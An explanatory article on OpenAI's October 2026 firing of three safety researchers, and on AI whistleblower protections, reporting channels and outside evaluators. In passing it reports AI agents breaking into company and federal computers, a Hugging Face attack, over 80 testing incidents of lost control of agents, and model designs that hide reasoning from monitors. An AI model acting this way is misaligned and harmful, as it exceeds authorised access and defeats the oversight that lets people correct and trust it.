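On September 1, 2026, The Information published details of a new technique that it said OpenAI had used in its Astra model. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

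Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him. A week later, OpenAI summoned all three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, writing that OpenAI accused the researchers of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

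Korbak and Balesni had reasons to be in touch with Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for AI companies to avoid certain model designs. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had taken out the company's secrets. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. All three researchers say they have never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

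They also say that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had done wrong. What they remember hearing differs from person to person.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with an outside party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
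| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and she reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

OpenAI has answered these accounts only in part. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, but did not explain what it did object to. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

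Korbak says OpenAI fired him over "the way I communicated with METR." He and Balesni both say that OpenAI's leaders mentioned his use of disappearing messages, so the company may have objected only to those messages and not to his talking to METR's investigators. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, since they protect the contents if somebody steals the phone, but they would also be useful to someone leaking secrets.

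On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget quotes their claim that they had stayed "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, and to set clear rules on contact with safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

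OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI mentions a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but does not describe it. OpenAI wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It also agreed with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI had already promised most of what they had asked for, so agreeing committed it to little that was new and does not help explain why it fired them.

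Korbak believes the real reason for the firing was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", according to the Associated Press (2026). Wang had coined the word "pacing" for a slowdown and signed the July letter.

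The sequence of events gives some support to each side. Mint notes that news of the dismissals came two days after The New York Times reported, on September 29, that OpenAI employees had complained to executives about security and testing. But the security team had inspected the phones about a week before the firings, so the article did not prompt the investigation. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism from Korbak and Balesni for several weeks. On the other hand, the investigation followed months of internal argument in which Balesni had pressed for restrictions on new model designs and Korbak had pushed for METR to have more access.

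Wang wrote that OpenAI had pushed out other people "under suspicious circumstances" before them. Aschenbrenner's supporters would count him among those people. Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI is also disputed, but it concerned child safety and adult content.

None of the three appears to have sued by early December. They had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators, but later in October the company announced that researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems in a pilot. METR has since hired Greenblatt.

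### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Suppose an OpenAI researcher writes to an outside expert, "Our next model has a new memory system, and we can't see what it is doing." She has both given a warning and revealed part of a secret design. If OpenAI fires her, it can truthfully say it did so because she revealed the design, but she may also be right that it would have overlooked the disclosure if she had not been criticising its plans.

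To find out which reason decided the matter, a court could look at how the company treated people who did the same thing without criticising it. Imagine that ten employees sent disappearing messages to outsiders and that three of them were outspoken critics. If the company had picked three of the ten at random to dismiss, the number of possible groups would be:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

The chance of picking exactly the three critics at random would be 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. If a company had picked those three, few people would believe that the critics' opinions hadn't influenced the choice.

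However, the comparison works only if all ten employees did something similar. If the three critics discussed unreleased models with outsiders and the other seven only arranged to meet outsiders for lunch, the company had a good reason to treat them differently. This problem will come up often at AI companies, because safety researchers are the people most likely both to criticise the company's plans and to work with outside evaluators. A strict but honest leak investigation would therefore catch many of the same people as one meant to punish critics.

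OpenAI called in other employees besides the three it dismissed. It has not said how many of them had also used Signal or whether they kept their jobs, though this information would help outsiders assess the dismissals. Employees can usually get such records only by suing, so they have to decide whether to sue before seeing them.

A company can also punish someone for an honest reason but make the punishment harsher for a dishonest one. Aschenbrenner claims something like this happened to him. He says that without the memo, he would have received a second warning instead of being fired. It is unclear whether something similar happened to Wang. She admits opening an email she should not have read, and OpenAI says it forgives honest mistakes, so they must disagree about whether hers was honest or about what else she did.

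Written reasons for a firing would help, because the employee could use them to show if the company later changed its story. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner why it was firing him, and looked worse when he repeated it in public. A company's lawyers might well conclude from this that it should say as little as possible. They would give the same advice to a company with a good reason for the firing, which may need to protect other employees' privacy or prepare for a lawsuit. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence about whether it had a good reason.

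California's newer burden-of-proof rules would probably not help the researcher who wrote to the outside expert, because SB 53 does not protect such messages.

### The security case for strict secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to investigate leaks and punish the people responsible. A model's weights fill very large files, which are awkward to steal, but an employee can explain a clever design in a short message, and a competitor who understands it can build its own version. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's designs as among the company's most closely guarded secrets. A company that spends billions of dollars on research cannot easily recover an idea once its rivals have it.

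Anthropic protects the same kind of information. In October 2026 it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks.

Hostile governments are also a concern. In his own memo, Aschenbrenner argued that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. If the company had taken his advice, it would probably have set stricter rules for sharing documents with outside researchers, and he might have broken them.

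The danger from a leak has also grown. In 2023 OpenAI's executives did not report the hack to the FBI because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that if someone else owned the company's latest technology, it probably would not do huge harm to society. Two years later, OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' computers. If a company inspects phones in 2026 over the kind of information it once let pass, it may simply be responding to the greater danger.

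Safety researchers have their own reason to want some designs kept secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's article "confused" but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If competitors read that a less transparent design makes models more powerful, they may copy it. Balesni had been urging the industry to avoid such designs, so a leak could have defeated his proposal.

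Disappearing messages make an investigation harder because an investigator who finds an empty chat cannot tell whether two people discussed a safety proposal or a secret design. A company can reasonably require staff to discuss confidential work on systems that keep a record, but it has to make the rule clear and apply it to everyone. The three researchers say that OpenAI's rules on outside contacts were not clear.

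The security argument is much weaker when the information stays inside the company. Aschenbrenner's memo went to OpenAI's board, whose job was to oversee the executives he was criticising, and no competitor learned anything from it. If the document he sent to outsiders contained secrets, OpenAI could justify penalising him for leaking it, but that reason doesn't apply to the memo.

### Whether the dismissals silenced others

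Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he is in a dispute with OpenAI, but he is also one of the people they would be most likely to tell. The company says employees still debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms. Both accounts could be true, because staff might argue freely in the office while avoiding outsiders.

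thezvi noticed that nobody at OpenAI had commented publicly on the dismissals, while former employees criticised them openly. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff that they "can be fired any moment". Serving employees may have kept quiet out of fear, but they may also not have known enough to take a side.

The dismissals had not stopped everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic from talking, as employees described unreleased models to Axios in November. But they spoke anonymously, whereas Korbak and Balesni had put their names to their criticism in September. The employees may have been afraid, or they may have stayed anonymous just because they were describing a secret test rather than giving an opinion.

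The number of concerns employees raised before and after October would be better evidence, as would the number of OpenAI staff who still work with outside safety groups, but the company does not appear to have published either figure. Almost a quarter of the July letter's first signatories withheld their names, which provides a rough baseline for another comparison. If a similar letter now attracted far more anonymous signatures from OpenAI than from its competitors, the dismissals would be a plausible explanation.

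In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Employees who worked on those tests could provide some of the missing information, so the state has a practical reason to care how companies treat employees who raise concerns. State law protects many reports to the attorney general, so the dismissals may have discouraged people from talking to outside testers more than from going to the state.

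## What would make reporting safer and more useful?

The experience of people who reported danger and lawbreaking in many older industries gives some idea of what would help AI employees. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines such cases to advise governments on how to design an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies.

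### Thirty earlier cases

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on interviews and news reports for each case, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. They gave a range when the sources left some cases unclear. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, so they gave the retaliation rate as 57–67%.

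| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, alone or among others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of them. Doubt that anyone would act discouraged at least 40%, and a ban on retaliation does not address that doubt.

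Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the law behind it:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of any penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
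6. Protect whistleblowers' identities from hackers.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The sample supports some of these better than others. It contains only people whose reports got through, so it cannot show what separates them from colleagues who kept quiet or whom everyone ignored. It also contains only well-known cases. Journalists may prefer stories with a named hero and a vengeful employer, in which case the study understates anonymity and overstates retaliation. And 30 is a small number. Even if the lists were perfectly representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would fit a wide range of true rates:

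0.567 ± 1.96 × √(0.567 × 0.433 / 30) ≈ 39% to 74%

AI companies also differ from most of the organisations in the sample. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, roughly seven times as many as Anthropic, and 43% of the cases involved governments, which do not pay their staff in shares.

### Paying whistleblowers

The US government already pays people who report certain kinds of lawbreaking. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government, and these citizens usually receive 15–25% of the money recovered, according to Beri and Baker. They suggest that an AI programme pay a higher percentage than the SEC unless the penalties are very large, because AI researchers may be giving up lucrative careers.

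The 30 cases provide little evidence on whether rewards work, since only four of the people had used a process that could have paid them. Experiments are more informative. A review that Beri and Baker cited found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, though experimental results conflict on whether money weakens moral motives. In a 2010 study of 26 people who had reported drug companies under the False Claims Act, the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all of them stood to be paid.

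A bill from New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of the fines or penalties recovered, according to The Business Times.

Rewards paid as a share of a penalty offer nothing when a company has broken no law, so they do least for reports of the dangers that worry insiders most. An engineer who discovered that a model might kill thousands would earn nothing if the company had followed every rule, while a colleague who reported a false statement in a safety plan might earn a lot.

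Whistleblower rewards set as a percentage of fines may be too small. California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. If the state shared 30% of that with a whistleblower, she would get $300,000, and if she thought the state had a one in five chance of winning, her expected reward would be $60,000. Many researchers would risk far more than that in unvested shares. A percentage also gives people a reason to delay reporting until the violation, and the fine for it, gets bigger.

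Rewards would probably work best for clear rules that are profitable to break. Beri and Baker give the example of smuggling AI chips into China in breach of American export controls. A government could also pay a fixed sum for a report that led a company to fix a serious but legal danger, though officials would have to decide which dangers were serious.

### Anonymous reports

Anonymity works only if the details in a report don't identify the person who made it. If eight people saw a test result, a company that learns of the report has only eight suspects. Four of the whistleblowers in the study sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it. An anonymous employee may also struggle to prove retaliation, because the company can say it didn't know who made the report. Some people may therefore be safer reporting publicly, where others can see how their employer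 responds.

A reporting channel is more useful if investigators can ask the whistleblower questions without learning who they are. OpenAI's internal hotline and the European AI Office's online channel both allow this. Reporting through a lawyer has the further advantage that the lawyer knows the client's identity and could later help show when the client made the report.

### An office that understands what it receives

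Employees have less reason to risk reporting if they suspect that nobody will act. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that any agency receiving reports about AI employ technical experts or have quick access to them. They also want deadlines, and cite the European Union's, which give an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide feedback. They think it equally important that some agency has the power to act on what it learns.

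A reporting programme can attract more reports than it can handle, as the SEC's has. The SEC received about 24,980 reports in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees sort the reports, which would be 500 to 830 per employee each year, or two to three every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer, but a biologist might need days to judge whether a single transcript contained a workable plan for a weapon.

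That transcript also creates the most serious problem with such an office. An office that held weapons plans and the secrets of every frontier developer would attract spies and thieves, and AI agents had already broken into several federal agencies by October 2026. The office could reduce this risk by taking reports in stages. The employee would first describe the danger without the details, and a trained official would then examine the evidence on the company's own computers and leave it there. This would require a legal power to inspect and officials who understand frontier models, many of whom would have friends or former colleagues at the companies they inspected, or own shares in them.

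### Independent advice

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, since a company's own lawyers have to act in the company's interest. It refers people to lawyers who work for free and offers grants for legal defence. Its Third Opinion service lets employees ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

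Stress is another reason to offer advice early. Half of the 26 people in the study of drug companies reported problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker had the impression that distress often affected their own subjects' decisions.

Good advice for the employee may be bad for the public. A lawyer has a duty to the client, and the safest course for a client with millions of dollars in unvested shares is usually to say nothing. Experts may not be able to help much if the employee has to leave out the details that make a model dangerous. But a lawyer can at least prevent avoidable mistakes, such as telling only a manager when the law protects people who tell the SEC. Independent advice is also one of the cheapest improvements available, and it needs no new law.

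### Three gaps in the federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a nearly identical amendment that he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026. But they find three gaps in the federal proposals. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) includes draft wording to fill them.

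The bills would help only people who have already spoken, by stopping companies from enforcing secrecy agreements against them. An employee who is still deciding whether to report may not know about this protection. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce the agreements. Gitau and colleagues propose a rule modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which would make it illegal to impose an agreement that people could reasonably take to forbid a protected report. The SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. If companies object that almost any secrecy agreement could be misread in this way, they could state plainly in the agreement that it allows protected reports.

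The bills also leave out people the company does not pay. Outside researchers do much of the testing of AI models, and a company can end their access when they find something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement, and letting them go straight to federal court.

Grassley saw a similar problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower section he helped write. In 2010 he complained that the Department of Labor's narrow reading of the law had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the employees whose cases were dismissed had worked for private subsidiaries of listed companies, and Congress extended the law to such subsidiaries that year.

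The best argument against covering outside testers is that most companies admit them voluntarily, and might admit fewer, or only those they expected to be friendly, if they could face a lawsuit each time they ended someone's access. Compulsory evaluation would remove that choice. The proposed wording would also not cover an academic who tests a public model without any agreement, although Sayidali and colleagues worry about such people too.

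The third gap concerns shares. The bill promises double back pay but does not mention equity, and in one California case, *Shah v. Skillz*, the court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. Suppose an engineer on that salary receives half of it in shares and spends 18 months out of work. She loses about $836,000. If the court counts only cash, the doubled award is:

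2 × (0.5 × $836,000) = $836,000

She would only get back what she had lost. If the court also counted her shares, she would get about $1.67 million. She could instead claim the lost shares under the bill's clause on compensatory damages, but she would have to decide whether to report before knowing whether the claim would succeed. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a few words to the bill so that back pay includes equity. This change has few obvious drawbacks, though courts would still have to value shares in private companies such as OpenAI.

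### Other proposed repairs

Gitau and colleagues would also remove the bill's requirement that a company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger, because an employer could cite any token response as a defence. Another amendment would create a presumption of retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, though the company could rebut it. California already has a similar rule, which could help Devin Kim, whom xAI dismissed about a month after he sent its lawyers his report on Grok. However, an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to gain protection.

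Foreign staff who lose their job can also lose their right to stay in the US. Gitau and colleagues propose letting those who make a credible showing of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while their case is pending.

They also propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of their worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million per violation.

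Their most contentious amendment would protect employees who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch helped write it, but in their own guide, published the same month, they advise against protecting public disclosure in American law because doing so would be unprecedented. The disagreement seems to be about what Congress might accept, since they note in both documents that other countries protect public disclosure. An employee who wrongly decides that a danger is imminent cannot make a published secret confidential again, so reporting first to a competent official recipient would be safer.

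### What companies have published

Employees usually raise a concern at work before they consider going to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies for this, though Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored the quality of companies' policies out of 10.

| Company | Whistleblowing policy published by January 2026 | Score, November 2025 |
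|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in 2024, with a longer version in January 2026 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | In part, in December 2025 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, or only fragments | 4.9 (for Google) |
| Meta | No, or only fragments | 2.2 |
| xAI | No, or only fragments | 1.0 |

The scores came before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own, so both companies might score higher now. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that it kept its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". OpenAI's policy also applies mainly to its own workforce, but the 2024 version was public, so AIWI could make 13 recommendations. The 2026 version at least partly met 8 of them.

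OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, its compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks executives are making a terrible decision may therefore be told only that the right people are making it with enough information, and AIWI found no way to appeal.

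The same document lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. That gives OpenAI some support in its dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October over their use of Signal, though it does not settle what they were allowed to discuss with outside safety organisations.

Jared Kaplan was the officer receiving Anthropic's anonymous reports by the time the company published its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI adds that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to promise to monitor how well its whistleblowing system works. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further routes: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

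### Whether staff trust the internal channels

A good policy achieves little if staff do not know about it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and its *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and it is campaigning for companies to publish more, so these accounts are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

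Figures from the SEC suggest that some of this caution is sensible. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, and that people who did so accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. If the two figures described the same population, the relative risk of reporting internally first would be:

(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. But some difference is likely, because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about.

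Companies could address much of this distrust by publishing how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what they changed as a result, and how many of the people who reported were still employed a year later. No frontier developer is known to do this regularly.

### The costs of more reporting

Easier reporting would bring in more false and trivial complaints. Suppose an AI office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 describe a real and serious danger. Its screeners recognise 90% of those and wrongly pass on 5% of the rest. Investigators would then get 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so only 27% of their investigations would find a real danger. If each took two months of an expert's time, the office would need about 11 full-time experts. The numbers are invented, but the workload seems manageable if the first screening is good. Beri and Baker argue that false reports weaken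 compliance mainly when they lead to penalties, because companies that expect fines whatever they do have less reason to obey the law.

Trivial complaints inside a company may even be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports received fewer and smaller government fines. This does not prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

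The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53, however. An employee can usually report a danger to an official without revealing technical secrets, but not when the danger is the design itself, such as a design that hides a model's reasoning.

Reporting could also make colleagues less frank. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that whistleblowing could make their companies unmanageable, and Joshua Achiam predicted in 2024 that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings. Nobody seems to have measured this at an AI company. Rewards would probably make colleagues more guarded, since an engineer might hesitate to admit a mistake to someone who could earn a share of the fine. Confidential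 channels should reduce the problem, because taking a worry to a discreet official harms the team much less than taking it to a newspaper. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that nearly all of them had tried an official channel before going to the press.

### What outside evaluators can replace

If outsiders could see everything that matters, employees would not need to take these risks. Anthropic has gone furthest towards allowing this. In October it gave METR access to its offices, hardware and internal tools, but not to some categories of information, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research was more limited, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of METR's shareable findings.

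Evaluators can replace employees as sources on questions that can be answered with tests and records. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was much better evidence than any employee's impression. Evaluators can also compare several companies, and they do not lose unvested shares if they publish bad news. But they depend on the companies for access, which gives them a different reason to be careful about what they publish.

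Evaluators also see mainly what the company shows them. For a review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received written answers, interviews with key employees and internal documents, including an unredacted draft of a review by one of Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic selected this material, and only someone who worked there could have known whether the company had left out a more worrying document. Access to the company's offices and systems should reduce this problem. Because architectures are excluded, however, evaluators may still not learn about a design that hides a model's reasoning until the company has built it.

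Employees may notice things that no one records, such as a manager deciding to skip a test or a colleague no longer being invited to meetings after asking awkward questions. Ganz and Koch cite figures showing that in other industries, whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. Because people try to hide fraud, the comparison applies more to a company that conceals test results than to one that has honestly misjudged a risk.

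Evaluators and employees would be most useful working together. An employee who knows which log is alarming can tell an evaluator to ask for it, and the evaluator can then check and describe it without naming her. SB 53 does not protect that conversation. Two of the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose might together protect it. One would count the evaluator as a potential whistleblower, and the other would protect anyone who lawfully helps a whistleblower make a report. If the evaluator then took the log to Congress or a regulator, the employee could argue that she was protected because she had helped.
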